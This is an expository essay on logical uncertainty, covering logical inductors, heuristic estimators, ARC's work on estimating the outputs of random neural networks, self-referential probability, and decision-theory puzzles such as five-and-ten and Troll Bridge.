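The price on day n of the sentence "the nth digit of pi is 7" must approach 0 or 1 as n grows, because a program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n, and a trader could use it to bet on the answer. For an example where the price should be near 0.10, Garrabrant and colleagues use much more distant digits. Their nth sentence concerns digit number Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) is already far too large to write out in decimal notation.

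Suppose the reasoner prices each of these sentences at 0.15. A trader that sells one share of each collects $150 for the first thousand. If a tenth of the digits are sevens, it eventually owes about $100, which leaves a profit of $50. If the price is 0.06, the trader can buy instead, spending $60 to collect about $100. In both cases it has to limit how many unsettled bets it holds at once to keep its possible losses bounded. Only prices that approach 0.10 prevent both strategies from making unlimited profits.

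A price of 0.10 assumes that no efficient method can pick out digits that are sevens more or less often than a tenth of the time. If 20% of the even-numbered sentences were true and none of the odd-numbered ones were, a trader could buy the first group and sell the second, and the prices would have to follow the pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues call a sequence pseudorandom with frequency p if the share of true sentences tends to p on every infinite subsequence that an efficient method can select, including methods that look at the market prices. They prove that the price of the nth sentence on day n then tends to p. The price of a sentence about a remote digit stays near 0.10 until there is better information about that digit, and finally goes to 0 or 1.

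This solves the problem of the 90% statistic that Demski's prior could not solve, at least for sentences in a sequence that a program can list quickly.

### General properties

The proofs of most of the other theorems also describe a trader that would exploit any prices without the property being proved.

The price of every sentence converges. If it kept moving between 0.30 and 0.50, a trader could buy one share at the low price, sell it at the high price and make 20 cents on every swing. The limiting prices are also coherent. If the price of a published theorem settled at 0.95, for example, a trader could buy a share every day and be sure of making 5 cents on each.

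Demski's approximation also converges to coherent probabilities, but a logical inductor's prices start to fit the logical relationships between sentences before anyone knows which sentences are true. For the program above, exactly one of "it outputs 0 on input n", "it outputs 1 on input n" and "it outputs 2 on input n" is true. The sum of their prices on day n tends to 1 as n grows, even if nobody has run the program on input n. Similarly, if exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the sum of the seven prices tends to 3. An agent could use such prices long before it knew which sentences were true.

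Logical inductors are also calibrated, with a qualification. Of the sentences priced close to 0.80 on their respective days, the share that are true converges to about 0.80 if it converges at all. But it may not converge. Suppose one remote digit of pi determines whether the first sentence is true, another determines the next 10, another the next 100, and so on. A price of 0.50 is right for each sentence, yet a billion true sentences in a row may be followed by ten billion false ones. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the share of true sentences keeps returning to about the right level.

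Calibration is a weak property because a reasoner can improve its record by assigning probability 0.80 to obvious truths. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the stronger result that no efficient method of selecting predictions reveals a consistent bias in the probabilities, as long as the share of true sentences among those selected converges.

A sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute has a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1, a property called non-dogmatism. Suppose the price of such a sentence φ fell towards 0. A trader with $1 could buy one share with its first 50 cents when the price dropped below 0.50, another with 25 cents when it dropped below 0.25, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. Because PA cannot refute φ, there would always be a plausible world in which φ was true and every share was worth $1, so the trader's possible gains would have no limit. Under a related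 theorem, the limiting price is at least C × 2^(−κ), where C is a positive constant and κ is roughly the length of the shortest program that prints the sentence.

If PA is consistent, the price of "PA is consistent" never approaches 1, because PA cannot prove that sentence. However, for any computable function f, the price on day n of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1. Like the price of "PA is consistent", the price of "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input" stays below 1 however many instances the deductive process confirms. Logical inductors therefore lack the ability, which the Gaifman condition provides, to become certain of a generalisation from its instances. The results of Sawin and Demski imply that logical inductors lack this ability because they are computable.

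Logical inductors can also handle empirical uncertainty. Suppose we add new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃, … to the language, with no axioms about them, and let each stand for one bit of observed data. The limiting prices then assign a probability to every finite string of bits. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a positive constant C such that the inductor gives every string more than C times its probability under the universal semimeasure, the formal version of Solomonoff's prior. (It is a "semimeasure" because its probabilities can add up to less than 1, as some programs stop producing output.) If the data follow a computable pattern, the limiting prices therefore predict them about as well as Solomonoff's prior does, apart from a fixed initial disadvantage.

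The universal semimeasure does not dominate the inductor in return. For any chosen bound, there are strings whose probability under the inductor is larger by a factor that exceeds the bound. This happens because the inductor gives positive probability to the set of all complete and consistent extensions of PA, whereas the universal semimeasure gives it zero. A reasoner therefore cannot get good beliefs about arithmetic by listing all sentences as a string of bits and conditioning Solomonoff's prior on more and more axioms.

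Conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence ψ gives a logical inductor for the original theory with ψ as an extra axiom. The conditional price of φ is the price of "φ and ψ" divided by the price of ψ, capped at 1. The logical induction criterion also constrains the inductor's beliefs about its own present and future prices.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes how an agent could use logical induction when it meets an unfamiliar program. The agent may have to act before it can prove anything about what the other program will do. It could treat the price of "this program will cooperate" as its degree of confidence and update it as more theorems appear. But this requires the price to be reasonable on a particular day.

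### No guarantee for any particular day

The criterion does not restrict prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on finitely many days. The reasoner could price every sentence at 0 on day 23 and still meet the criterion. The results about pricing theorems before their proofs arrive are stronger than convergence, because they concern the price of the nth sentence on day n, but they also allow any finite number of exceptions.

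No program can compute how long to wait for a logical inductor's prices to get close to their limits, because those limits are coherent and no program can compute how fast guesses converge to a coherent assignment. Garrabrant and colleagues show that this holds even for theorems alone. If a program could name, for every theorem and every margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1, we could use it to decide which sentences PA proves, and no program can decide that.

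The algorithm may be slow to correct a mistake. If a trader never risks as much as $1, like the one in the table, none of its budgets affects its orders, so its total weight in TradingFirm is 2^(−k), where k is its position on the list. The firm's total gain is less than $1, and the other traders can cost the firm at most $2, so the trader's own profit can be anything up to 3 × 2^k dollars. For the hundredth trader on the list, this limit is about 4 × 10^30 dollars. At a profit of 60 cents per share, the proof allows the algorithm to price about 6 × 10^30 theorems at 0.40 before it has to stop. The real number might be much smaller, but the proof gives no reason to expect this.

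The running time is also enormous. For every list of prices it tries, MarketMaker checks the firm's order against every assignment of truth values to the sentences involved. Fifty sentences have about 10^15 assignments, and the number of sentences keeps growing as more traders join. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and note that its exact running time depends on the order in which it lists traders and prices.

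Even a much faster logical inductor would not resolve Savage's objection that a calculation may take more effort than it is worth, because the algorithm assigns probabilities to whatever sentences its traders mention, without selecting which calculations to do. An agent that has to know by noon whether a bridge design is safe cannot direct the algorithm to the relevant calculations. Logical induction is best understood as a standard for good reasoning with unlimited time, and as a proof that a program can meet it.

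### Estimates based on explicit arguments

A logical inductor relies on experience. It prices a sentence about a remote digit of pi at 0.10 because traders would make money if it didn't. A mathematician might reach the same figure by arguing that there are ten possible digits and no known reason to favour any of them. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask whether a formal method exists for making estimates from such arguments.

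*Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* starts from a rule that number theorists often use informally. If we have probabilities for A and B but know of no connection between them, we should presume that they are independent and multiply the two probabilities to estimate the probability of both. We can revise the estimate if we later notice a connection.

A simple way to estimate how many pairs of primes differ by 2 between 10,000 and 10,100 is to treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent. A number x of about this size is prime with probability 1/ln x, or about 1 in 9.2, so the probability that both are prime is about 1 in 85, which gives about 1.2 pairs in the range. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes has smaller effects in the other direction. Christiano and colleagues estimate that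 all known corrections together increase the probability by about 30%, which raises the expected number to about 1.6 pairs.

There are four, starting with 10,007 and 10,009. Four or more would occur about 7% of the time if the pairs were scattered at random with an average of 1.6. Chance matters less over longer ranges. Applied to every x up to one million, the corrected formula predicts about 8,250 pairs, and the true number is 8,169.

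An unnoticed connection can cause much larger errors than chance. The same method, without corrections, predicts just as many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one number in each pair must be even. Christiano and colleagues give a subtler example. Presuming independence suggests that a³ + b³ = c³ has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, with about three among values up to one million, but it has none. Any solution would generate others through an algebraic identity, and every large solution would have to come from smaller ones in this way. The initial estimate gave a probability of 1 that a solution exists, so such probabilities do not account for the possibility that the argument has missed something.

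Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that gives a best guess at a mathematical quantity based on a set of arguments. It always gives an answer and revises it when it receives further arguments, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof. The researchers want the estimates to meet six conditions.

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
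- Estimates add up in the way that expected values do.
- If someone supplies a proof that a quantity is at least 0, the estimate is at least 0.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments makes no difference.
- The estimate of a product is the product of the estimates, unless some argument connects the two quantities.

Simple proposals fail even on small examples. Suppose an estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint of the tightest two. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with nothing else provable about them. The estimator returns 1/2 for each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These estimates add up to 2, but the four products always add up to 1.

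In 2022 Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six conditions, even for Boolean circuits, which combine input bits through operations such as "and" and "or". The task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. In one small circuit, two operations share an input, so treating the inputs to every operation as independent gives 15/32 instead of the true value, 1/4. The group's best attempt tracks selected correlations between parts of the circuit, but it often returns probabilities below 0 or above 1.

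They also accept that valid arguments can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the initial estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate away from the truth. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can exploit this, much as they could mislead the reasoner in *All Mathematicians are Trollable*.

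Christiano and colleagues argue that earlier work on logical uncertainty, including logical induction, does not solve their problem. A logical inductor would not change its price for a statement about primes just because someone presented a convincing heuristic argument. It could learn to give such arguments weight after they led to good predictions, since traders who used them would grow richer. That would reproduce mathematicians' habit of relying on such arguments without explaining which ones are valid. However, logical inductors exist and meet a precise criterion, while a general heuristic estimator has so far been specified only as a list of conditions.

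### Competing with random sampling

Christiano, Neyman and Xu wrote their paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group that wants to use heuristic arguments to understand neural networks. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) added another condition, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In 2025 ARC turned to a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding the outputs of neural networks.

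*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) achieves this in one setting. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network in which each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to each result. Given one particular network with randomly chosen weights, the task is to estimate its average output over random inputs. The usual method is to run the network on many inputs and average the outputs.

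Wu and colleagues calculate approximately how each layer transforms the known distribution of the inputs, without running the network. They describe each distribution by its cumulants, which are the averages, the covariances between pairs of values, and higher-order quantities that measure departure from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. They track cumulants only up to some order K, with a few adjustments, so in effect they presume that more complicated connections are absent. Christiano and colleagues had proposed a version of this method in 2022 to formalise the presumption of independence, but considered it inadequate as a general estimator.

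The method works well on random networks. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, it can reach a given small error in time proportional to the network's width n (the number of values in each layer), whereas sampling needs time proportional to n². The proof covers networks whose fixed functions are polynomials. In experiments with a more common function and a width of 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers (those between input and output) and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

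The new method's advantage over sampling is greatest for rare events. A sample of 5,695 inputs reveals almost nothing about a one-in-a-million event, because the event will probably not occur in it. With a similar amount of computation, the new method had a relative error below 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in rare events because of AI safety. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* sets out a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

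These guarantees apply only to networks with random weights. Training gives the weights a structure that makes the presumption of independence unreliable, just as the algebraic identity does for sums of cubes. Wu and colleagues expect an estimator for trained networks to need information about how training produced the weights. They conjecture that, with that information, reasoning about a system's structure can always match or outperform any other way of estimating its behaviour. If so, it would be possible to estimate how often one chess program would beat another without having them play. They have not proved the conjecture, and even for random networks they do not know whether any such method can match sampling when the number of layers grows without limit.

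## Beliefs about one's own beliefs

A program that assigns probabilities to arithmetical sentences must also assign them to sentences about itself, because arithmetic can describe programs. An embedded agent needs beliefs about itself to predict what it will think or do later, but some self-referential sentences are paradoxical.

### A sentence about its own probability

By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 1/2", where P(G) is the probability that a particular agent assigns to G. Suppose the agent's probabilities are coherent and it knows them exactly, meaning it is certain of every true comparison between one of them and a fraction.

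- If P(G) is below 1/2, the agent is certain of this. That makes it certain of G, so P(G) = 1.
- If P(G) is above 1/2, the agent is certain that it is not below 1/2. That makes it certain that G is false, so P(G) = 0.
- If P(G) is exactly 1/2, the agent is again certain that it is not below 1/2, so P(G) = 0.

Each case ends in a contradiction, so no coherent agent can know its own probabilities exactly.

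Even a much weaker assumption leads to a contradiction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers a reasoner with the axiom that if it is certain of something, it is certain of being certain. Let λ be equivalent to "I am not certain of λ". If the reasoner were certain of λ, it would be certain of being certain of λ, and therefore certain that λ is false. It cannot be certain of both λ and its negation, so it is not certain of λ. This conclusion is λ itself, so the reasoner has proved λ. Since it is certain of whatever it proves, it is certain of λ, which contradicts the conclusion that it is not.

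The proof of Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth uses the liar, a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true". If an agent gave every sentence probability 0 or 1 and knew these probabilities exactly, "has probability 1" would work as a truth predicate within its beliefs, which the liar rules out.

One standard response to the liar paradox is to use a tower of languages, each of which defines truth for the one below. Mercier and colleagues note that something similar is possible within arithmetic, where for any fixed number of alternations between "for all" and "there exists", some formula defines truth for the sentences within that limit. Another response is to treat the liar as neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) objects that many self-referential sentences of practical interest then become undefined too, and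 that there is no way to test within the language which ones are undefined. *How to express selfreferential probability* adapts this response to probabilities by giving some sentences a range, which may be as wide as 0 to 1, instead of a single probability.

### The reflection principle

In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to give every sentence a single probability and still let the agent describe its own probabilities almost exactly.

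They start with a theory T, such as Peano arithmetic (PA) or set theory, and add a new symbol, written here as Prob, about which T's axioms say nothing. P(φ) is the number the agent actually assigns to φ, and Prob(⌜φ⌝) is its own expression for that number. The reflection principle requires the following for every sentence φ of the extended language and all fractions a and b:

If a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Prob(⌜φ⌝) < b) = 1.

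If the probability of a sentence φ lies strictly between a and b, the agent is certain that it does. Therefore, if the agent gives any positive probability to "a ≤ Prob(⌜φ⌝) ≤ b", P(φ) is in that range. Otherwise P(φ) would lie strictly outside it, and the agent would be certain of that.

G is now equivalent to Prob(⌜G⌝) < 1/2. The principle still rules out values of P(G) above or below 1/2, so P(G) must be exactly 1/2. The agent is then certain that Prob(⌜G⌝) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and it is equally certain for each closer pair of fractions on either side of 1/2. But it gives probability 1/2 to the claim that Prob(⌜G⌝) is below 1/2, because that claim is equivalent to G. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky describes the same result for the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". The agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the probability it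 assigns to this sentence is a tiny bit under 0.3.

No real number is below 1/2 and also above 1/2 − 1/k for every positive whole number k. But a proof that these conditions conflict could use only finitely many of them, and some number slightly below 1/2 satisfies those. So T cannot rule out a value infinitesimally less than 1/2, and the agent's beliefs remain coherent.

### Why such an assignment exists

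Let P and Q be coherent assignments that give T's axioms probability 1. Q describes P if Q gives probability 1 to "a < Prob(⌜φ⌝) < b" whenever P(φ) lies strictly between a and b. P obeys the reflection principle if it describes itself.

For the sentence G alone, we can plot the possible values of Q(G) against P(G). Q(G) must be 1 when P(G) is below 1/2 and 0 when P(G) is above it. When P(G) is exactly 1/2, Q can assign probability 1 only to Prob(⌜G⌝) being extremely close to 1/2, so Q(G) can have any value from 0 to 1. The graph therefore has a vertical line at 1/2, which the diagonal Q(G) = P(G) crosses at height 1/2. If Q had to assign probability 1 to Prob(⌜G⌝) being exactly 1/2, Q(G) would have to be 0 there, and the diagonal would miss the graph.

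To handle all sentences at once, the proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to rules that take each point to a set of points. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* goes through the argument. The set of coherent assignments is convex (it contains every weighted average of its members) and compact, as the theorem requires. Three more conditions have to hold.

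- Some Q describes each P. We can interpret Prob as the function P itself and let Q give probability 1 to every sentence that is then true.
- If two assignments describe P, so does any weighted average of them.
- If P₁, P₂, … converge to P, Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, and each Qₖ describes Pₖ, then Q describes P. This works because if P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, so does Pₖ(φ) from some k onwards. The corresponding Qₖ are certain of this, and so is their limit Q.

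Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that some P describes itself. The last condition would fail if Q also had to be certain of exact equalities, since P(φ) might equal 1/2 even if no Pₖ(φ) does.

### What the reflection principle costs

The agent can never settle whether its probability for G is exactly 1/2. In the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, one of the paper's authors calls this limitation modest and compares it to programming, where relying on exact comparisons between decimal numbers is unwise.

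A more serious problem is that no program can compute P, because P is coherent over arithmetic. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which presents joint work with Sam Eisenstat, describes a program whose estimates converge to a probability assignment that obeys the principle. Statements about the assignment's own probabilities use the formula that defines it, so they no longer need a new symbol.

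If a formula defines P, T might prove something about P that conflicts with the reflection principle. The construction therefore begins by searching for a proof in T that P does not behave in a particular way. If it finds one, it makes P behave that way. A consistent T cannot contain such a proof, because T could also prove that the search finds it and that P therefore does behave that way. So the search never succeeds, and T cannot rule out any finite description of P's behaviour. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* acknowledges that this makes P less useful to an agent, which would want to reason in T about its own probabilities.

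The agent also cannot be certain that it obeys the reflection principle. Let C be a sentence equivalent to Prob(⌜C⌝) < 1, and suppose the agent is certain that its probabilities are coherent and obey the principle. It can reason that if its probability for C were below 1, it would be certain of that fact and therefore of C, so the probability would be 1. It concludes that the probability is 1 and C is false, so P(C) = 0. But 0 is below 1, so by the principle the agent is certain that Prob(⌜C⌝) < 1 and therefore certain of C, which contradicts P(C) = 0.

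### How a logical inductor prices the sentence

A logical inductor's probabilities are the prices that a program computes each day, so arithmetic can describe them without a new symbol. Let χₙ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of χₙ on day n is below 1/2". χₙ is difficult to price on day n, but once the program has computed that day's prices, PA can prove or refute χₙ, and its price eventually goes to 1 or 0.

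Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n tends to 1/2. If the price were 0.40 on infinitely many days, a trader could make 60 cents per share by buying on those days. If it were 0.60 on infinitely many days, a trader could make the same profit by selling. The traders' orders must vary continuously with the price, so they can't stop abruptly at 1/2, but they can shrink to zero over an interval as narrow as 2^(−n). The price is therefore within 2^(−n) of 1/2 from some day onwards.

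The theorem also holds for any other fraction p strictly between 0 and 1, with the price tending to p. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner, who asks how likely it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. Becoming confident that the claim is true makes it false, and vice versa. The stable response is a probability so close to 80% that you cannot tell whether the scanner will show a value above or below it. For a logical inductor, no efficient method can find a consistent bias in these prices, and the share of true sentences keeps returning to about p.

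*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares χₙ to the unexpected hanging, a paradox in which a judge tells a prisoner that the execution will come on a day the prisoner does not expect.

An earlier post, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, proposed convergence to 1/2 as a test for any good method. A program M is meant to predict the output of a program E, which runs M and reverses the answer. If M answers 1 with probability q, and E's run of M uses separate random bits, M is right with probability 2q(1 − q). This is highest at q = 1/2, where M is right half the time. According to the post, an earlier algorithm called the Benford learner very likely fails this test, because it searches for fixed kinds of pattern rather than optimising its accuracy.

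### Knowing one's current prices

The introspection theorem covers sentences that are not paradoxical as well. Take any sequence of sentences φₙ that an efficient program can write down, and let aₙ and bₙ be bounds between 0 and 1 that can depend on the prices in the same continuous way as a trader's orders. Choose positive margins δₙ that tend to 0 and are easy to compute. Then there are positive errors εₙ, also tending to 0, such that on every day n:

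- if the price of φₙ is between aₙ + δₙ and bₙ − δₙ, the price of "today's price of φₙ is between aₙ and bₙ" is above 1 − εₙ;
- if the price of φₙ is below aₙ − δₙ or above bₙ + δₙ, the price of that same sentence is below εₙ.

For example, suppose the bounds are 0.60 and 0.80 and today's margin is 0.01. If φₙ costs 0.70, the claim that its price is between the bounds should cost nearly $1, and if φₙ costs 0.85, the claim should cost almost nothing. If φₙ costs 0.805, the theorem guarantees nothing about the claim. The paradoxical sentences avoid contradiction because their prices end up inside these margins.

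Like the reflection principle, this theorem lets an agent know its own probabilities only approximately. The reflection principle applies to every sentence at once with an infinitely small error, but it requires an uncomputable assignment of probabilities. A program can compute a logical inductor's prices, but εₙ may be large for a long time. But the logical inductor can determine on a later day whether the price of χₙ on day n was below 1/2, whereas the agent that obeys the reflection principle stays uncertain about G forever.

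### Trusting one's later prices

In ordinary probability theory, a detective who knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is the murderer should already believe it today. Logical inductors have a similar property, although their probabilities also change through computation alone, without new evidence.

On day n, a logical inductor's expected value for a quantity X between 0 and 1 is the average of its prices for the sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", and so on up to "X > (n − 1)/n". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the difference between today's price of φₙ and today's expected value of its price on a later day, such as day 2n, tends to 0 as n grows.

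Suppose φₙ costs 40 cents today, and a bundle of shares that will pay out φₙ's day-2n price costs 60 cents. A trader can sell the bundle and buy a share of φₙ. On day 2n, it sells the share for what it owes on the bundle and keeps the 20-cent difference. A logical inductor's prices cannot keep allowing this trade.

This property alone does not show that the inductor treats its later prices as better informed. It should also defer to them. For example, if it learned that its price for φₙ on day 2n would be above 0.90, it should give φₙ a probability of at least 0.90 now. This requirement is too strong when stated with a sharp threshold. Suppose φₙ is equivalent to "the price of φₙ on day 2n is below 1/2". If the inductor learned that the price would be 1/2 or more, it should conclude that φₙ is false and give it a probability near 0.

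The self-trust theorem therefore uses a continuous threshold. Let w be a weight that is 0 if the later price of φₙ is at or below a chosen level pₙ, rises continuously as the price exceeds pₙ, and reaches 1 when the price is δₙ above it. Let 1(φₙ) be 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false, and write Eₙ for the expected value on day n. The theorem states that

Eₙ(1(φₙ) × w) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(w), apart from an error that tends to 0.

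If we divide both sides by Eₙ(w), the left side becomes roughly the probability of φₙ given that its later price will be above pₙ, and the inequality requires this to be at least pₙ. The theorem is informative only if the inductor assigns a reasonable probability to the later price exceeding pₙ, because if Eₙ(w) tends to 0, both sides do too, and the inequality holds whatever probability the inductor assigns to φₙ.

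The inductor can still expect to do better than its later self on the paradoxical φₙ if it learns the exact later price. It gives φₙ a probability near 0 if it learns that the price will be exactly 1/2, but about 1/2 if it learns only that the price will be extremely close to 1/2.

### Believing that one's beliefs are true

An inductor that knows its current prices and defers to its later ones does not have to believe that everything it believes is true. If "believes" means "gives a price above 0.99", every logical inductor has false beliefs. For each day n, there is a sentence equivalent to "the price of this sentence on day n is below 0.995". The day-n prices of these sentences tend to 0.995, so from some day on the inductor believes each day's sentence. Infinitely many of the sentences are false, because the share of true ones keeps returning to about 0.995 and would otherwise tend to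 1. The same argument works for any threshold below 1.

A logical inductor over PA believes exactly the theorems of PA, if believing a sentence means that its price tends to 1. The inductor learns to expect no contradiction in PA within any computable length. It learns to expect the same of set theory, a stronger theory, provided that set theory is consistent. If an efficient program can write down a sequence of inconsistent theories, the price on day n of "the nth theory is inconsistent" tends to 1, even if the shortest contradictions are very long.

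By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic (PA) proves "if PA proves S, then S is true" only if it proves S. So for every sentence S that PA does not prove, a logical inductor over PA never becomes certain of this conditional.

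## Reasoning about one's own choice before making it

An agent that can prove facts about programs can also prove facts about what it will do next. Suppose a program has to take either a $5 note or a $10 note, cares only about money, and knows its own source code. It could search for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take a, I get u" and then take the note with the higher u, but some agents that choose this way take the $5.

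### The five-and-ten problem

The wiki entry *5-and-10* describes the mistake informally. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 knows that it always takes the larger amount. It supposes that it will take the $5, infers that $5 must be more than $10, and so takes the $5.

The problem arises in the formal version because logic counts "if X, then Y" as true whenever X is false. So if the agent takes the $5, the sentence "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true.

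Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with two short programs, an agent and a universe. Let A be the amount the agent takes and U the amount the universe pays it, which always equals A. The agent spends a long time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "(A = 5 → U = x) and (A = 10 → U = y)", where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. It takes $5 if it finds a proof with x greater than y, and $10 otherwise.

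Let S be the sentence "(A = 5 → U = 5) and (A = 10 → U = 0)". One can reason about the two programs in Peano arithmetic (PA) as follows.

1. Suppose PA proves S.
2. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. The universe pays $5, so A = 5 → U = 5 is true.
4. A = 10 is false, so A = 10 → U = 0 is true.
5. Both halves of S are true, so S is true.

PA therefore proves □S → S, and by Löb's theorem it proves S. If the agent searches long enough, it finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

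Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although every step in it is valid and S is true. More thinking doesn't help the agent. Experience doesn't help either, because the agent never takes the $10 and so never sees what it would have received.

Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice that spurious proofs are a problem for agents of this kind. Vladimir Slepnev then constructed an example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which picks the action or policy the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance.) Slepnev's agent checks a proof that some action is best and takes that action if the proof is valid. A malicious proof searcher can give it a valid proof that makes it choose badly.

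A real agent can't be certain that its hardware will run its code correctly, but this uncertainty does not remove the problem. If the agent is 95% sure that it is in the situation above, the same argument can still hold conditional on its being in that situation.

### Keeping the agent from predicting itself

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair known as the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". Before its main search, the agent checks whether there is any action that PA proves the agent will not take. If there is, the agent takes that action immediately. If everything PA proves is true, no such proof exists, because the agent would make its conclusion false. The rule also eliminates the spurious proof. PA can easily prove "if I take the $10, I get $10". If PA also proved "if I take the $10, I get nothing", it would prove that the agent does not take the $10, which it cannot do.

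Changing the order of the search can have the same effect. *UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies an agent that can use an oracle to check whether PA proves any given sentence. For each action, the agent goes down a list of possible payoffs and records the first u for which PA proves "if I take this action, I get u". It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

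Suppose the list for the $10 starts with 0 and the list for the $5 starts with 5. If PA proved that the agent won't take the $10, it would prove every sentence that begins "if I take the $10". The agent would then record 0 for the $10 and take the $5. So PA can prove that if "I won't take the $10" is provable in PA, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the sentence, and the agent takes the $5. If the list for the $10 starts with 10, a proof of "I won't take the $10" would make the agent record 10 and take the $10, so the argument fails.

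Benson-Tilsen proves that the only order that guarantees the best action, whatever the true payoffs are, is one that starts every list with the highest possible payoff. Searching for the shortest proofs first is less reliable. It works in the simple five-and-ten problem, where the correct proofs are very short. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that if we replace the universe with an equivalent program that is harder to analyse, the correct proofs get longer while the spurious ones stay about the same length.

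Benson-Tilsen objects that the chicken rule makes the agent deliberately sabotage its self-knowledge, and that an agent able to rewrite its own code might delete the rule. The rule also applies only to proofs. *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures the number it is about to choose, so that a brain scan reveals its choice without any proof in PA.

For an agent that reasons with probabilities, the corresponding rule is to take any action that has probability 0. This prevents division by zero when the agent conditions on an action it is certain not to take. However, Benson-Tilsen warns that if the agent's probabilities obey the reflection principle, the rule may guarantee each action only an infinitesimal probability.

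Even when the conditional probabilities are well defined, they may be poor guides to action. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe an agent that is almost certain to take a bad action and would take the best one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Given that it takes the best action, it is probably damaged and would have to pay a large sum for a reset, so the best action looks worse than it is.

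### Learning what an action leads to

An agent with a logical inductor could instead learn the consequences of its actions from experience. Suppose it faces the five-and-ten problem every day. It uses the inductor's prices to calculate its expected payoff conditional on each action, then takes the action with the higher expected payoff. Scott Garrabrant showed in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) that this agent may take the $5 every day.

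In his example, one trader starts with most of the wealth and bets each day that the payoff will be low if the agent takes the $10. This makes the $10 look bad, so the agent takes the $5. The bet was conditional on the agent taking the $10, so it lapses, and the trader has the same money to bet the next day. A comment on the post points out that an inductor modified to give probability 1 to whatever has been proved so far would solve this problem. But an agent also needs to handle cases where it can't prove what each action leads to and has to generalise from experience.

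Another repair, called epsilon-exploration, is to take every action at random with some small probability ε. The wealthy trader now loses money whenever the agent tries the $10, and the agent learns to take the $10 on all but about a fraction ε of days. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those days as a separate case and learn nothing about the others.

An agent that makes many decisions may find even a small chance of a terrible action unacceptable. It can also draw the wrong conclusion from exploration, because an action taken unpredictably may have different consequences from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent applying to be a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer might not foresee or punish a random theft, but would not hire an agent that steals whenever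 it would benefit.

Garrabrant's example adds a predictor no more powerful than the agent. The agent gets a reward for taking the $10 and a much larger one if the predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor can't predict when the agent will explore, so its prediction is the same whichever note the agent takes when exploring. The agent therefore learns that taking the $10 is always better, and it loses the larger reward.

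### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a case in which the chicken rule itself leads to a bad argument. Abram Demski presents it as a story called Troll Bridge. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying where it is. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll will blow up the bridge and the agent will get −10. In the first version, the troll does this only if PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, so crossing is safe.

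The agent searches for proofs of the best payoff first, so it crosses only if it finds a proof of "if I cross, I get 10". Let B be the sentence "if I cross, I get −10". The following argument can be formalised in PA.

1. Suppose PA proves B, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. Because it crosses, it must have found a proof of "if I cross, I get 10".
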